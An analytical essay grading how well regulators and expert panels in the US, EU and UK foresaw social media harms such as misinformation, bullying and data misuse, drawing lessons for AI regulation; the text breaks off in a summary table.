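# How well regulators foresaw the harms of social media, and what their record implies for AI

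## What it means for a regulator to have foreseen a harm

Between about 2008 and 2019, public bodies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom wrote a good deal about where social media were heading. They published foresight reports, which describe how a technology may develop over a set period, usually ten years, to inform policy. They also ran consultations, which formally invite written views before a decision. Their privacy orders and merger approvals rested on predictions too, though usually unstated ones. For example, a regulator that approves a takeover expects it to do little harm.

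By the end of the period, the same governments were blaming the services for damage to children, elections and public safety. *Renewing regulation*, a report on how regulators could adapt to new technology, counted the attacks on the integrity of the 2016 US presidential election as one of two global crises of regulation in a decade, along with the 2008 financial crisis. How much of this regulators foresaw matters now because governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) based on similar forecasts. But it is hard to test whether regulators should have seen the harms coming.

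### The services and the regulators

A platform is a service that hosts, ranks and distributes what its users post. In 2008 many platforms did little ranking and listed posts with the newest first. Platforms rank posts with a recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. A typical system gathers the posts it could show a person, estimates how likely that person is to click, comment, share or keep watching each one, combines the estimates into a score using weights that the company sets, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It then uses the person's reactions to make its next estimates.

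Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, comments and time spent. A platform funded by advertising has a reason to raise it, since people who spend more time on the service see more advertisements, and many recommender systems are designed to increase it for that reason. Harm can therefore come from how posts are ranked as well as from the content of any one post, and a forecast that mentions only bad posts and bad people misses harm from ranking.

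The bodies that might have acted had quite different powers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In privacy cases it has usually accused a company of breaking its own promises to users, then settled for an order, often lasting twenty years, that binds the company's future conduct. It could not normally fine a company for a first violation of the ban, only for breaking an order. The FTC and the Department of Justice both review mergers, and the FTC can sue to block one. The FTC had no authority over what users posted, and a 1996 statute shielded platforms from most lawsuits over their users' posts.

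The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt. It enforces competition law itself and can block a large merger or attach conditions to it. EU agencies such as ENISA, which deals with network security, assess risks and give advice but cannot order a company to do anything. National authorities enforced privacy law. The Commission gained direct supervision of the largest platforms only with the Digital Services Act of 2022.

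In the UK, ministries draft bills and publish strategies, and Parliament passes the laws. Parliament's select committees can call witnesses and publish findings, and the government replies but doesn't have to follow them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversaw broadcasting and telecoms and had a duty to promote media literacy, so it surveyed children's internet use for years before it could regulate social media companies. It gained powers over video-sharing services in 2020 and general powers under the Online Safety Act of 2023. Regulators tend to look for harms that their own powers can address. The FTC's powers were well suited to a broken promise about personal data, but no regulator's powers suited a lawful feed that showed a teenager a great many lawful posts.

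### Four questions and four grades

Four questions, put to each document about each harm, separate foresight from a lucky phrase:

1. Did the document name the harm?
2. Did it give the harm's mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from the service to the injury?
3. Did it rank the harm as important, compared with the other things it discussed?
4. Did it lead to action aimed at that harm?

The answers to the first three questions determine the grade. A harm is foreseen if the document named it, explained its mechanism, and treated it as important. It is partly foreseen if the document named it but left out the mechanism or the importance, and missed if the document did not name it. A false alarm is a harm that the document predicted but that later evidence does not support at the scale feared. The fourth answer accompanies the grade but does not change it, because a staff report can describe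 a danger accurately without leading to any action.

Suppose a ministry wrote in 2010 that "children will face risks online", and good evidence later showed that platforms worsened eating disorders in some teenage girls. The grade for eating disorders would be "missed", even though the ministry appears to have been right, because its forecast names a group of victims and a place but no harm. Bullying, fraud, lost sleep and approaches from sexual predators would fit it equally well. The forecast does not rank the risks, and it gives no mechanism, so an official could not tell from it whether to check users' ages, train teachers, remove posts or change how feeds are ordered. The ministry might still act, perhaps with a leaflet telling children not to talk to strangers, but that would do nothing for a girl whose feed fills up with dieting videos.

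If the ministry had written that social networks would expose some girls to posts encouraging them to starve themselves, it would have partly foreseen the harm. That sentence names the harm but gives no reason to think a platform would be worse than a magazine, which could do the same. To earn the top grade, the ministry would also have had to say something like "a system that ranks posts by engagement will learn which girls linger on dieting posts and show them more, and this will affect more children than contact with strangers will." That forecast would deserve credit because it could have turned out wrong. The feeds might have worked differently, or contact with strangers might have affected more children.

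### Hindsight and other traps

The largest threat to a fair result is that anyone scoring these documents today knows what happened next. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after it has happened than it was before. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, described the first experiments on it. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false.

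In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than the students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the result, the gap was still 9.2 points.

The outcome students believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed that the British had won rated the importance of one detail, that British officers learned caution only after heavy setbacks, at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, against 4.28 for students who had read no outcome. Somebody who reads a 2010 policy paper knowing about the 2016 election is in much the same position. A passing line about foreign propaganda will stand out to them, although its writers may have given it no more thought than the forty lines around it.

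The experiment has a mixed record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. But there is other evidence for the bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed a literature of more than 800 papers that had found it in medical diagnosis, court cases, auditing and public policy. The bias seems to be real, though of uncertain size.

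*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might do some good. Roese and Vohs found that it helps to consider other ways the outcome could have come about. The scoring therefore relies on features of the text that do not depend on what happened later: the exact wording, the space given to the harm, the dangers ranked above it, and the recommendations. It counts failed predictions as well as correct ones, because a document that listed fifty dangers would be bound to be right about a few.

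Roese and Vohs also distinguish using hindsight to plan, which is learning, from using it to judge the skill of people who could not have known. A grade of "missed" applies to a document, and whether the people who wrote it were at fault depends on what evidence they could have had when they published it.

Vague forecasts are also a problem, because they are hard to prove wrong. Fischhoff pointed out that if someone puts the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%, nobody can prove that person wrong, because the decade happened only once. History refuted only an estimate of 100%. Official documents often say that a harm "may" or "could" occur, and those forecasts are just as hard to refute. The scoring does not penalize hedging, which is often honest, but it gives credit only when a document said enough about the harm and its mechanism for later evidence to count against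 it.

Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. In July 1908 Lord Willoughby told the House of Lords that newspapers had reported 932 motor accidents and 215 deaths in the previous year (Hansard, 1908). But he urged Parliament to concentrate on dust, which spoiled market gardeners' produce and smothered people who lived beside the road. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, answered that counties such as Hampshire were already laying dustless surfaces. Road authorities later sealed the main roads, and dust stopped being a national grievance. Someone judging Willoughby's speech in 1960 might have called the dust a false alarm, even though the complaint had helped to get the roads sealed.

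The same could be true of, for example, a warning about strangers contacting children on social networks, if companies tightened their settings in response. Whether a warning was a false alarm therefore depends on the fourth question: did anyone act against the harm first, and did it stay rare even where nobody acted? Without an answer to the second part, the grade is provisional.

The choice of documents can distort the result. A collection of famous documents would make regulators look too good, because people remember warnings that came true and forget the dull reports published beside them, while a collection built by critics would make them look too bad. The sample here covers several kinds of document from three jurisdictions, but it was not drawn at random, and it cannot include what officials discussed and never published. A tally of its grades is therefore not an estimate of how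 often regulators in general get things right.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, also used the motor car of 1908 as his example in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which makes the best-known argument that regulators can hardly succeed. To avoid a technology's harms, someone has to foresee them while the technology can still be changed. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see those effects, but cars had become very hard to change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote Collingridge's statement that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control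 has become costly and slow".

David Collingridge argued that a technology becomes hard to control once it is widely used because of what he called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Those that quickly came to depend on social media included advertisers, news publishers and small businesses that had nowhere else to display their goods.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and favored corrigibility, which means choosing options whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. Croy objects that this still requires prediction, because nobody in 1908 could have planned to monitor air pollution without some idea that it needed monitoring. He concludes that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that reliable prediction is a matter of degree. Liebert and Schmidt (2010),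 in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness matters for social media. Facebook passed a billion users in 2012, and whether a document from that year counts as early is open to argument.

The grades can still test the dilemma. If Collingridge's account fits social media, the earliest documents should mostly miss the harms, and the later ones should name them accurately and lead to slow, expensive action. If early documents named a harm and its mechanism but no action followed, that would instead suggest weak powers, other priorities or reluctance to burden a growing industry.

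Ethical foresight methods are meant to ease the first half of the dilemma. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, use the term for techniques, including expert surveys and written scenarios, for identifying a technology's moral problems early enough to act on them. Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, favours forecasting specific devices and uses because this uncovers more problems than studying only what is inherent in the technology, though he accepts that some forecasts will be wrong.

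Two of the documents date from 2008, when Facebook had about 100 million users. One is an FTC report on the coming decade of consumer technology, and the other is a European Commission consultation that dealt with social networking. They belong in the sample because the harms appeared in the years that followed, so the evidence needed to check them now exists. A forecast made in 2019 for the ten years to 2029 can't yet be fully checked, because a harm it predicted may still appear.

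## Ten-year outlooks by the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK government

The FTC's outlook began as three days of public hearings in Washington in November 2006, called "Protecting Consumers in the Next Tech-ade". The agency had held similar hearings in 1995 and published a report in 1996. Its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, opened the new hearings by assessing that report. She said it had been right about privacy, security and the protection of children but had not foreseen spam, spyware or viruses, according to the transcript of the first day, the FTC's *Protecting Consumers in the Next Tech-ade* (2006). She thought this record was good enough to justify trying again.

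More than 100 academics, marketers, engineers, entrepreneurs and lawyers spoke. Most of the time on the agenda was for advertising, shopping, payment cards, tracking chips and new gadgets, while social networking had 75 minutes (FTC, 2006). Officials met in private on a fourth day.

### What the speakers said

Majoras drew lessons from the past, including that competition protects consumers and that the FTC could often deal with new problems under existing law. She used Facebook to show how much power consumers had online. Two months earlier, the company had introduced its News Feed, which automatically told members what their friends had changed on their pages. More than 600,000 members joined a protest group within two days, and by the end of the week Facebook's president had apologized and altered the feature.

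Facebook kept the feed itself. That afternoon Chris Kelly, the company's chief privacy officer, told the social networking panel that 60 percent of members came back every day, and that Facebook was working on sponsored stories to place in the feed. In 2006 the feed looked like a privacy mistake that the market had corrected in three days, but years later its ranking by engagement became one of the main complaints against Facebook.

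Four of the panel's six speakers came from social networking companies. When the moderator polled the audience, almost 60 percent said they had never taken part in a social networking site. The panel met the day before the congressional elections, and the panelists spoke of politics as one of the benefits of social networking. MySpace had counted more than 88,000 political and social causes among its pages, and over two million Facebook members had interacted with an issue group or a candidate's profile. None of the panelists suggested that anyone might use the same tools to deceive voters.

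The other two speakers were more worried. danah boyd, a researcher at Berkeley who studied teenagers online, explained that, unlike ordinary talk, what people said on these sites lasted, anyone could search or copy it, and the speaker could not see who was listening. She said that copying made bullying easier, because a teenager could paste a private conversation onto a public page and nobody could tell whether it was genuine. Anne Collier, who wrote a newsletter about children's safety online, said that the young people most at risk online were those already at risk offline. She wanted experts on self-harm and drug abuse, as well as the police, to take part in the discussion.

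The second day's transcript, also from the FTC (2006), includes a good early description of a recommender system. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research talked about "preference machines", which record what many people buy and click on, work out which people are alike, and recommend products or content on that basis. He added that search companies watched what users clicked and kept adjusting their rankings and advertisements to raise revenue. Horvitz was concerned about privacy and proposed keeping the data on people's home computers. Deirdre Mulligan, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the problem went further, since companies could use the same methods to narrow the information each person received or to charge people different prices.

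B. J. Fogg of Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab sent a ten-minute video about what he called persuasion profiling. A website would record which kinds of appeal worked on a visitor, use them again on the next visit, and perhaps sell the record the way agencies sell credit reports. A political campaign could then adjust its site to each visitor's weaknesses. Fogg also expected people to manipulate videos and post them on sites that took no responsibility for them. Much of the day had been about privacy, he said, but "the next layer is about vulnerability". The moderator called the talk stimulating and said that time had run out, and Mulligan spent the last few minutes on data storage.

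Fogg now describes this on his website as a warning to policymakers. It was one, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem. He gave as much prominence to the danger that video games would teach players false ideas about cause and effect, and that worry has proved much less important since.

### What the FTC staff kept

Sixteen months later, FTC staff published a 35-page report, *Protecting Consumers in the Next Tech-ade* (2008). They expected user-generated content to be among the dominant developments of the coming decade and thought it posed three challenges for consumer protection.

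The longest discussion concerns children's privacy. Teenagers were posting their names, addresses and phone numbers, and some sites let anyone read them, so a criminal could find a child offline or steal an identity. The staff quoted a survey in which 55 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a profile. The FTC (2006) had already told Congress that sites urgently needed safety features. It also enforced a law requiring sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and in 2006 it had obtained a $1 million penalty from the social networking site Xanga for breaking that law.

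The staff also worried about undisclosed endorsements. Companies were paying ordinary people to praise products on blogs and message boards, and readers mistook the praise for a customer's honest opinion. Finally, they expected advertising to become hard to police, because it could appear in so many new places and marketers could now produce thousands of slightly different versions of one advertisement. That last point also applies to political advertising, although the staff were thinking only of commerce.

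The staff's account of behavioral targeting is the strongest part of the report. Advertisers tracked people's habits online and offline, built a profile of their preferences, and used it to choose which advertisements to show and when. The staff doubted that consumers understood this was happening, and feared that firms would fail to secure the data or would misuse it. In December 2007 they had proposed that firms tell people about data collection, protect the data, get consent before using old data in materially different ways, and take particular care with medical information and information about children. These principles were a guide to self-regulation, in which an industry writes and applies its own rules. The agency's later privacy cases against Facebook concerned similar conduct.

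In all of this, the staff considered targeting only in terms of what happens to the data. They didn't ask how a well-targeted message might affect the person who received it, which had been Fogg's subject.

The staff wrote very little about misinformation, less than about Blu-ray's defeat of the HD-DVD disc format. They said that user-generated content includes reviews, entertainment, information "and, sometimes, misinformation". They later wrote that consumers may have trouble telling which online sources are reliable, and suggested teaching them while they shop.

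The report describes AI as a feature of "smart" products. The staff cited Horvitz's talk and expected AI within ten years to help with customer service, find colleagues who were away from their desks, and suggest products that people might like. They treated recommender systems as a convenience, and the only danger from AI they mentioned was to privacy, if companies collected personal information to make the products work.

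For all these problems, the staff proposed the four tools the FTC already used: law enforcement, consumer education, encouraging self-regulation, and research. They argued that industry bodies had the knowledge and the economic incentive to respond quickly. This argument has some force for fraud, which drives customers away from honest firms, but it is much weaker where the industry earns its money from the harmful practice.

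| Harm | Named? | Mechanism given? | Ranked as important? | Action aimed at it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Foreseen |
| Undisclosed paid endorsements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Foreseen |
| Strangers using profiles to find children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Foreseen or false alarm, depending on later evidence |
| Misinformation | Yes | No | No | Consumer education only | Partly foreseen |
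| Bullying | No | No | No | No | Missed |
| Compulsive use | No | No | No | No | Missed |
| Harm to mental health | No | No | No | No | Missed |
| Political manipulation | No | No | No | No | Missed |
| Market power of platforms | No | No | No | No | Missed |

The grade for misinformation is generous. The staff used the word and saw that people might be confused, but they were thinking of shoppers and gave no reason to expect false claims to spread further on a platform than elsewhere.

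Market power came up at the hearings, but in connection with other companies. *The Download* (2006), a summary by the law firm Venable, records one FTC commissioner's warning that telephone and cable companies could use their market power to endanger open competition on the internet. Vint Cerf, who worked for Google, feared that the same companies would interfere with content. A footnote in the staff report says that products which don't work with one another may raise competition concerns, but the main text says that the FTC's job is to make sure buyers know about such limits, not to make products work together.

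In fairness to the staff, they were writing about the FTC's own agenda, and the FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, not bullying in schools. The sites were also different then. MySpace had 85 percent of the teenagers with a profile, and people there mostly visited one another's pages. Facebook did not add its Like button until 2009. Compulsive use would have been easier to see a little later. In October 2010 MIT Technology Review (2010) reported Fogg's view that if people checked Facebook compulsively it was "no accident", and noted that he had taught many people who now worked at Facebook and Google.

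The defense doesn't cover everything, because a source the staff cited described some of the missing harms. One footnote lists boyd's four features of online talk. On copying, it repeats her point that nobody can tell whether a pasted conversation is real, but omits the bullying she said this would lead to. The footnote does mention predators, whom the FTC was already warning parents about.

### *Future Identities*

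The British government's outlook, *Future Identities*, relied on commissioned research instead of hearings. Its subject was how British people's sense of who they are would change over the next ten years. Foresight, a program in the Government Office for Science, published it in January 2013. The office advises ministers.

The project took a year. Foresight commissioned 20 reviews of existing research, including one called *Identity and social media*, from experts in fields from computer science and criminology to the humanities. Senior academics oversaw the work, and officials from the relevant departments reviewed it. The team sorted the evidence into social, technological, economic, environmental and political causes of change, then identified their implications for six areas of policy, including crime, health and extremism.

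The report also has scenarios. Foresight's team chose events and trends that might plausibly occur in the next decade and invented two people, Esther and Dylan, to live through them. Esther cares little about her religion or ethnicity, and her friends and hobbies matter most to her when she is online. Dylan is conscious of being Welsh at work and is more religious at home. The characters help officials see that one trend can affect people differently, but they are less useful for finding a harm that nobody has thought of, because the team had to choose the events first.

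The UK report's central idea is "hyper-connectivity", or being constantly connected online. Sixty percent of British internet users belonged to a social network, up from 17 percent in 2007. The report's summary says that the internet lets people find others like themselves and also "promulgate misinformation, which can quickly become widely disseminated", and that social change might become more volatile as a result. This goes well beyond the FTC staff's single word. It names the harm and part of the mechanism, speed and contact between like-minded people, but it omits the platforms' role in choosing what spreads and takes up only one sentence of a five-page summary. The government's press release, *Notions of identity will be transformed in the next decade*, asked officials to widen internet access, improve computer skills, adapt to virtual communities, keep policing and the law up to date,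 and respond faster. The report had partly foreseen the problem of misinformation, but none of these requests addressed it.

Foresight's best forecast was about the loss of anonymity. It said that phones, social media, location tracking and facial recognition could in time be combined to let someone look up personal information about a stranger in the street. This warning was in the summary, where ministers would see it. By 2020 the American company Clearview AI was selling police forces a face-search tool built from photographs it had taken from social media and other websites. This harm counts as foreseen because Foresight identified both the technologies that would be combined and what people would lose.

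The UK report was unusually definite about social cohesion, predicting that communities in the UK were "likely to become less cohesive over the next 10 years". That forecast was clear enough to test, but it attributed the change mostly to an aging population, migration and the decline of older loyalties. Online communities were only one influence among several, and the report added that constant connection could strengthen some groups. It only partly foresaw social media's effect on cohesion, because it never explained how a platform would divide people.

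Foresight also partly foresaw social media's role in extremism, one of the six policy areas. The summary says that greater diversity, falling trust in authority and the spread of new technology "may all pose challenges" for officials dealing with extremism. It is hard to imagine any evidence that could have refuted this. The summary does not say how social media would contribute, for example whether recruiters would use it to find people or whether recommendations would lead people to recruiters.

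The report is more specific about crowds. According to the report, phones and social networks allowed people who had never met to assemble quickly, and shared identities could do good, as at the 2012 London Olympics, or harm, as in the 2011 riots. By 2013 this was more a description of recent events than a forecast.

The summary discusses fake identities as a kind of crime, in which someone gathers enough of a victim's personal details to impersonate them. It predicts that criminals will have more opportunities as people put more personal and financial data online, and that the police will get better at spotting patterns of crime in the same data. Identity theft was therefore foreseen. However, many of the fake accounts that caused alarm after the 2016 US election belonged to invented people and were used only to post about politics. The summary does not mention accounts of that kind, so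 political deception counts as "partly foreseen" at best.

Young people appear in the summary mainly as a generation that has grown up online and is relaxed about privacy. The danger it describes for people who broadcast their lives is that an employer might later find something embarrassing. The paragraph on health and wellbeing covers green spaces, the built environment, drugs that improve memory, and reproductive technology, but not young people's use of social media. Elsewhere the report notes that some people socialize more successfully online and feel that they have found their true selves there, which is a real benefit and may well have been supported by the research reviewed. But the summary was meant to tell ministers what they needed to know, and it left out harm to young people's mental health, so that harm was partly foreseen at best.

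### What invited experts can see

Foresight acknowledged that nobody could be certain how social media would develop, noting that people had failed to predict text messaging and the spread of mobile phones. Majoras had made a similar point in 2006, listing famous people who had been wrong about the telephone, television and the home computer.

Neither group did badly, though, at predicting the spread of things that already existed. The FTC staff expected people to pay by phone, scan square codes for product information, and receive advertisements based on their location. All three already existed as trials or in Asia, and all are now ordinary. The two clear successes on harm also involved existing practices. Advertisers were already building profiles, and companies were already paying people to praise products, so someone who knew the business in 2006 only had to predict more of both.

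Harms that depended on a change in the product were harder to foresee this way. Relying on reviews of published research, as Foresight did, adds a further delay, because academics need time to study a service and publish, and the service may have changed by then. Reviews written in 2012 could draw on a good deal of research about profiles and friendships, but much less about how several years of scrolling through a ranked feed affects a fourteen-year-old.

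The subject an official body chooses also affects what it foresees. The FTC staff sorted what they heard into things that might deceive or injure a consumer, and Foresight sorted its evidence by the interests of government departments. Neither scheme had a category for the design of recommender systems. Foresight's summary mentions companies that mine personal data, but not that platforms decide what their users see.

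Speakers at an official hearing described how a preference machine works, how a campaign might exploit a voter's weaknesses, and how copied messages help bullies. These warnings did not reach the report meant to guide the agency, because the staff set out to summarize major trends and did not count one speaker's warning as a trend. This seems the most avoidable loss. It matters for the Collingridge dilemma because some of the knowledge came early enough. In 2006 Facebook had only about 11 million members and was still fairly easy to change.

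Still, the staff could not have kept everything. A speaker on the marketing panel forecast that conventional television would probably remain at least 100 times as popular as online video, and he had viewing figures to support this. A report that gave every speaker's prediction equal weight would have included his too, and a reader in 2008 would have had little reason to believe Fogg over a speaker who had figures.

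## Expert panels and risk surveys

The FTC's staff and the Foresight team each wrote for a government that wanted to know how to use its powers. Between 2009 and 2016, four other groups, none with a law to enforce, asked experts about new technology or its dangers. ETICA was an EU-funded research project. ENISA, the EU's network security agency, studied the risks that teenagers face online. The World Economic Forum surveyed experts about the world's gravest risks. A team of British academics asked a panel how governments were likely to deal with harmful posts.

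People in that position might have foreseen more than the FTC's staff, and in some areas they did. Where they fell short, it was usually because of a choice they made before any expert gave an opinion, such as which documents to read or how to group the people at risk.

### How ETICA drew up its list

The ETICA project (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications) ran from 2009 to 2011. It tried to identify the information and communication technologies that would matter to society in the next 10 to 15 years and to find their ethical problems early. The difficulty of foreseeing such problems early is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma. *What Does the Future Hold?* (Stahl, 2011), by the project's coordinator, describes its method.

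The team read 27 documents from research institutions and from governments and funding bodies, including national research strategies and EU calls for proposals. They expected these sources together to give a fair picture of what was coming, because funders decide what researchers will work on and institutions know what they are already working on. Members entered every technology they found in a shared database, checked one another's entries, and stopped when further documents added nothing new, with 107 technologies and 70 applications. They merged overlapping technologies until about 20 remained, then cut these to 11 after several rounds of discussion. The 11 were AI, robotics, cloud computing, quantum computing, virtual or augmented reality, the "future internet", bioelectronics, neuroelectronics, human–machine symbiosis, ambient intelligence and affective computing.

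Social networks are not on the list, although Facebook passed 500 million users while the project was running. Stahl does not discuss the omission, but the method helps explain it. Calls for proposals describe what governments would like researchers to invent, and inventing Facebook did not require a grant. Many of the changes that mattered most to its users, such as the Like button, were product decisions inside the company and were unlikely to appear in a national research strategy beforehand. If a document did mention social networks, the team would probably have classed them as an application, and it dropped several candidates for that reason. The team also saw little need to look at "present hypes" unless larger changes lay behind them, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds.

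Stahl concedes that the choice of sources may have been too narrow and suggests adding news media, or even fiction. Newspapers would have helped, since they were writing about Facebook often by 2011.

The team also drew its ethical problems from existing literature, with a group at Delft University of Technology collecting what scholars of computer ethics had written about each of the 11 technologies. The group found a great deal on AI and robotics and almost nothing on quantum computing or bioelectronics, so it listed hardly any issues for those two, although a thin literature may only mean that nobody had studied them yet. For "future internet", the technology on the list closest to social media, many of the issues were worse versions of problems people already met online. Privacy came up for most of the technologies. ETICA therefore partly foresaw the misuse of personal data, as a general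 concern not tied to any platform, but missed the other harms of social media.

One part of the work came closer to anticipating social media than the list suggests. Stahl pooled the main features of all 11 technologies and described the kind of life they would create together. Devices would recede into the background, and people would no longer need a keyboard or screen to use them. The devices would model each user's body, thinking and emotions to anticipate what that person wanted and act without instructions. People would come to rely on them, and the devices would gain considerable power over what people did. Stahl also doubted whether human preferences are consistent enough for a machine to model, a doubt that applies directly to recommender systems that treat a click as a sign of what someone wants. But he was writing about intelligent homes and brain implants, and we can connect the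 passage to a Facebook feed only with hindsight.

### What ETICA expected of AI

ETICA's horizon of 10 to 15 years from 2011 ends between 2021 and 2026, so its expectations of AI can now be checked. The team was right that AI would become important to society in that time, but less successful at deciding how much priority AI deserved.

Two specialists in the ethics of European institutions compared each technology with the values in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the opinions of official ethics committees. CORDIS reports that they judged four technologies to have a "very high" likelihood of raising ethical issues, because of their possible effects on human dignity. The four were robotics, neuroelectronics (which connects electronics to the nervous system), human–machine symbiosis, and ambient intelligence (surroundings full of sensors and computers that adapt to the people in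 them). The specialists rated AI "high", the next level down, along with affective computing, which detects and responds to emotion.

Other members of the project were cautious or hopeful about AI. The technology assessors warned that hype could distract from a promising technology, citing AI, which had been through two "winters" after failing to meet exaggerated expectations. The gender researchers listed AI among several technologies that could improve equality in the labor market. The lawyers found that EU law had barely addressed any of the 11 technologies.

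This was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2011. Both AI winters had happened, and the success of neural networks in image recognition, which revived commercial interest in AI, came a year later. The ratings also measured the threat to dignity, and a brain implant may well threaten dignity more than a chatbot does. Even so, brain implants are still rare and mostly medical, while AI has reached the general public, so a ministry that had allocated its effort by these ratings would have started with the wrong technology. The team had said that it might have overlooked the most important technologies and issues altogether, and that this was normal for a foresight project.

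### A scenario about a 13-year-old girl

ENISA's *Cyber-Bullying and online Grooming* (2011) starts with a fictional person, which avoids the problem of choosing the right technology. Twelve experts from universities, consultancies and companies, including a Google employee taking part as an individual, wrote a story about a girl called Kristie living in 2012, then worked out what could go wrong for her and others like her.

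Kristie has a laptop, a smartphone and two profiles on the same social network. Her parents know about one profile, and on the other she claims to be 18. Classmates pretend to be a group of friends and invite her to join. They collect personal details, mix them with lies, share the result in a private group, and threaten to tell her parents about the second profile. She feels unable to ask anyone for help. Then she meets Jeffrey, who says he is a teenager and encourages her to trust only him. Her parents find out the day before she is due to meet him, and the police arrest a 35-year-old man.

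The experts used the story to list 21 things worth protecting, such as a child's reputation, a phone, or the right to be treated with dignity. They matched these with weaknesses and threats to derive 23 risks, of which 13 were to teenagers, seven to parents and teachers, and three to governments and the police. They ranked serious loss of physical or mental health from grooming or bullying first among the teenagers' risks. They thought it fairly unlikely, but put it first because its effects could be the worst of all, and victims had died.

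ENISA's scenario describes in detail how a predator could use data to approach a child. He could use software to infer a good deal about her from her friends' profiles, even when her own was locked, and then pose as someone with the same taste in music. The tools in the story have invented names, but researchers had already shown that the technique worked. This account is much fuller than anything in the FTC staff's report, and ENISA foresaw both bullying and the misuse of personal data.

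ENISA only partly foresaw harm to mental health. In its account, the harm always comes from someone who intends it or who misuses data. But the story also hints that heavy use could be a cause. Before the bullying begins, Kristie's parents have noticed how much time she spends online and tease her about becoming a "techno-junkie". Later she withdraws from her family, stays in her room with her laptop, and gets worse grades. The experts treated these details as warning signs of abuse, and none of the 23 risks is about how much time people spend online. Compulsive use counts as partly foreseen under the same generous standard that gave the FTC staff credit for one word on misinformation.

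Part of the reason is that the group wrote a list of 26 assumptions before it assessed any risks. It assumed, for example, that social networks would accept whatever age a user gave and would not check whether a child's online friends were suitable. These assumptions accurately described the sites in 2010, but the group treated them as fixed, so it could not identify them as causes or propose changing them. The experts warned that different assumptions might have produced different risks.

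The study presents recommendations as a benefit. Kristie "greatly enjoys" the suggestions that online shops make from her purchases, and the list of things worth protecting includes the pleasant experience of a shop that adapts its offers to each customer's profile. Many people did like these features, and recommending a DVD is very different from showing a depressed girl posts about self-harm. But nobody in the group seems to have asked what would happen if the same method were used to recommend other people's posts.

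### Digital wildfires

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2013* came out in the same month as *Future Identities*. It has five pages on misinformation, which got one sentence in Foresight's summary. The report is evidence of what a well-informed person could have foreseen in early 2013, but it isn't part of any regulator's record, because the Forum is a private organization with no regulatory powers.

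More than 1,000 experts from business, government, universities and civil society rated 50 risks from 1 to 5 for their likelihood over the next ten years and for their impact. They rated severe income inequality the most likely, at 4.14, and a major failure of the financial system the most damaging, at 4.05. "Massive digital misinformation" was one of the 50 but was in neither top five, so it scored no higher than the fifth-placed risks, which scored 3.83 for likelihood and 3.92 for impact. Economic risks filled many of the top places, which is not surprising five years after the financial crisis.

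The Forum's editors took misinformation more seriously than the survey's respondents had. They examined three combinations of risks in depth, including one centered on misinformation that they called "digital wildfires". They saw two situations as the most dangerous.

The first is a moment of high tension, when a false report can do damage before anyone corrects it. In 2012, 30,000 people from Assam fled the Indian city of Bangalore after text messages warned that they would be attacked. In the second, information circulates in a bubble of like-minded people who resist correction. The editors thought such bubbles were a greater problem where posts are less public, as among friends on Facebook, because people trust what their friends send them and outsiders do not see it. They imagined two such groups holding opposite false beliefs, each reinforcing its own, with no shared source of news to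 correct them.

The editors also knew that some people would spread falsehoods on purpose. During a special election for the US Senate in Massachusetts, a network of fake Twitter accounts had spread links to a website that smeared one of the candidates. The editors asked, but did not answer, what would happen if the source of a digital wildfire were "a nation state or an international institution". Less than four years later, Russian operatives were using fake accounts in an American presidential election.

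The World Economic Forum's report deserves some credit for its pages on misinformation, which are specific and include a claim that could have turned out to be wrong, that falsehoods last longer among friends who already agree with one another. The credit should be limited, because the same report discusses the discovery of alien life and a rogue state dimming the sun. The report attributed the spread of misinformation to the speed of the network and to users' choices, such as passing on a fake photograph because it was entertaining. It did not consider the platform's own part, including the possibility that a recommender system might learn to favor such photographs.

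Misinformation therefore counts as foreseen, except for that gap in the mechanism. Political manipulation was only partly foreseen, because the report contains just one example of it and one unanswered question about it. Regulators could easily have read the report. The US Federal Communications Commission and the European Commission were both taking part in a Forum project on governing digital media, which the report describes on the page where its discussion of wildfires ends.

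| Exercise | Harm | Named? | Mechanism given? | Ranked as important? | Action aimed at it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETICA | Misuse of personal data | Yes | In general terms | Yes | Advice only | Partly foreseen |
| ETICA | Other harms of social media | No | No | No | No | Missed |
| ENISA | Bullying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advice only | Foreseen |
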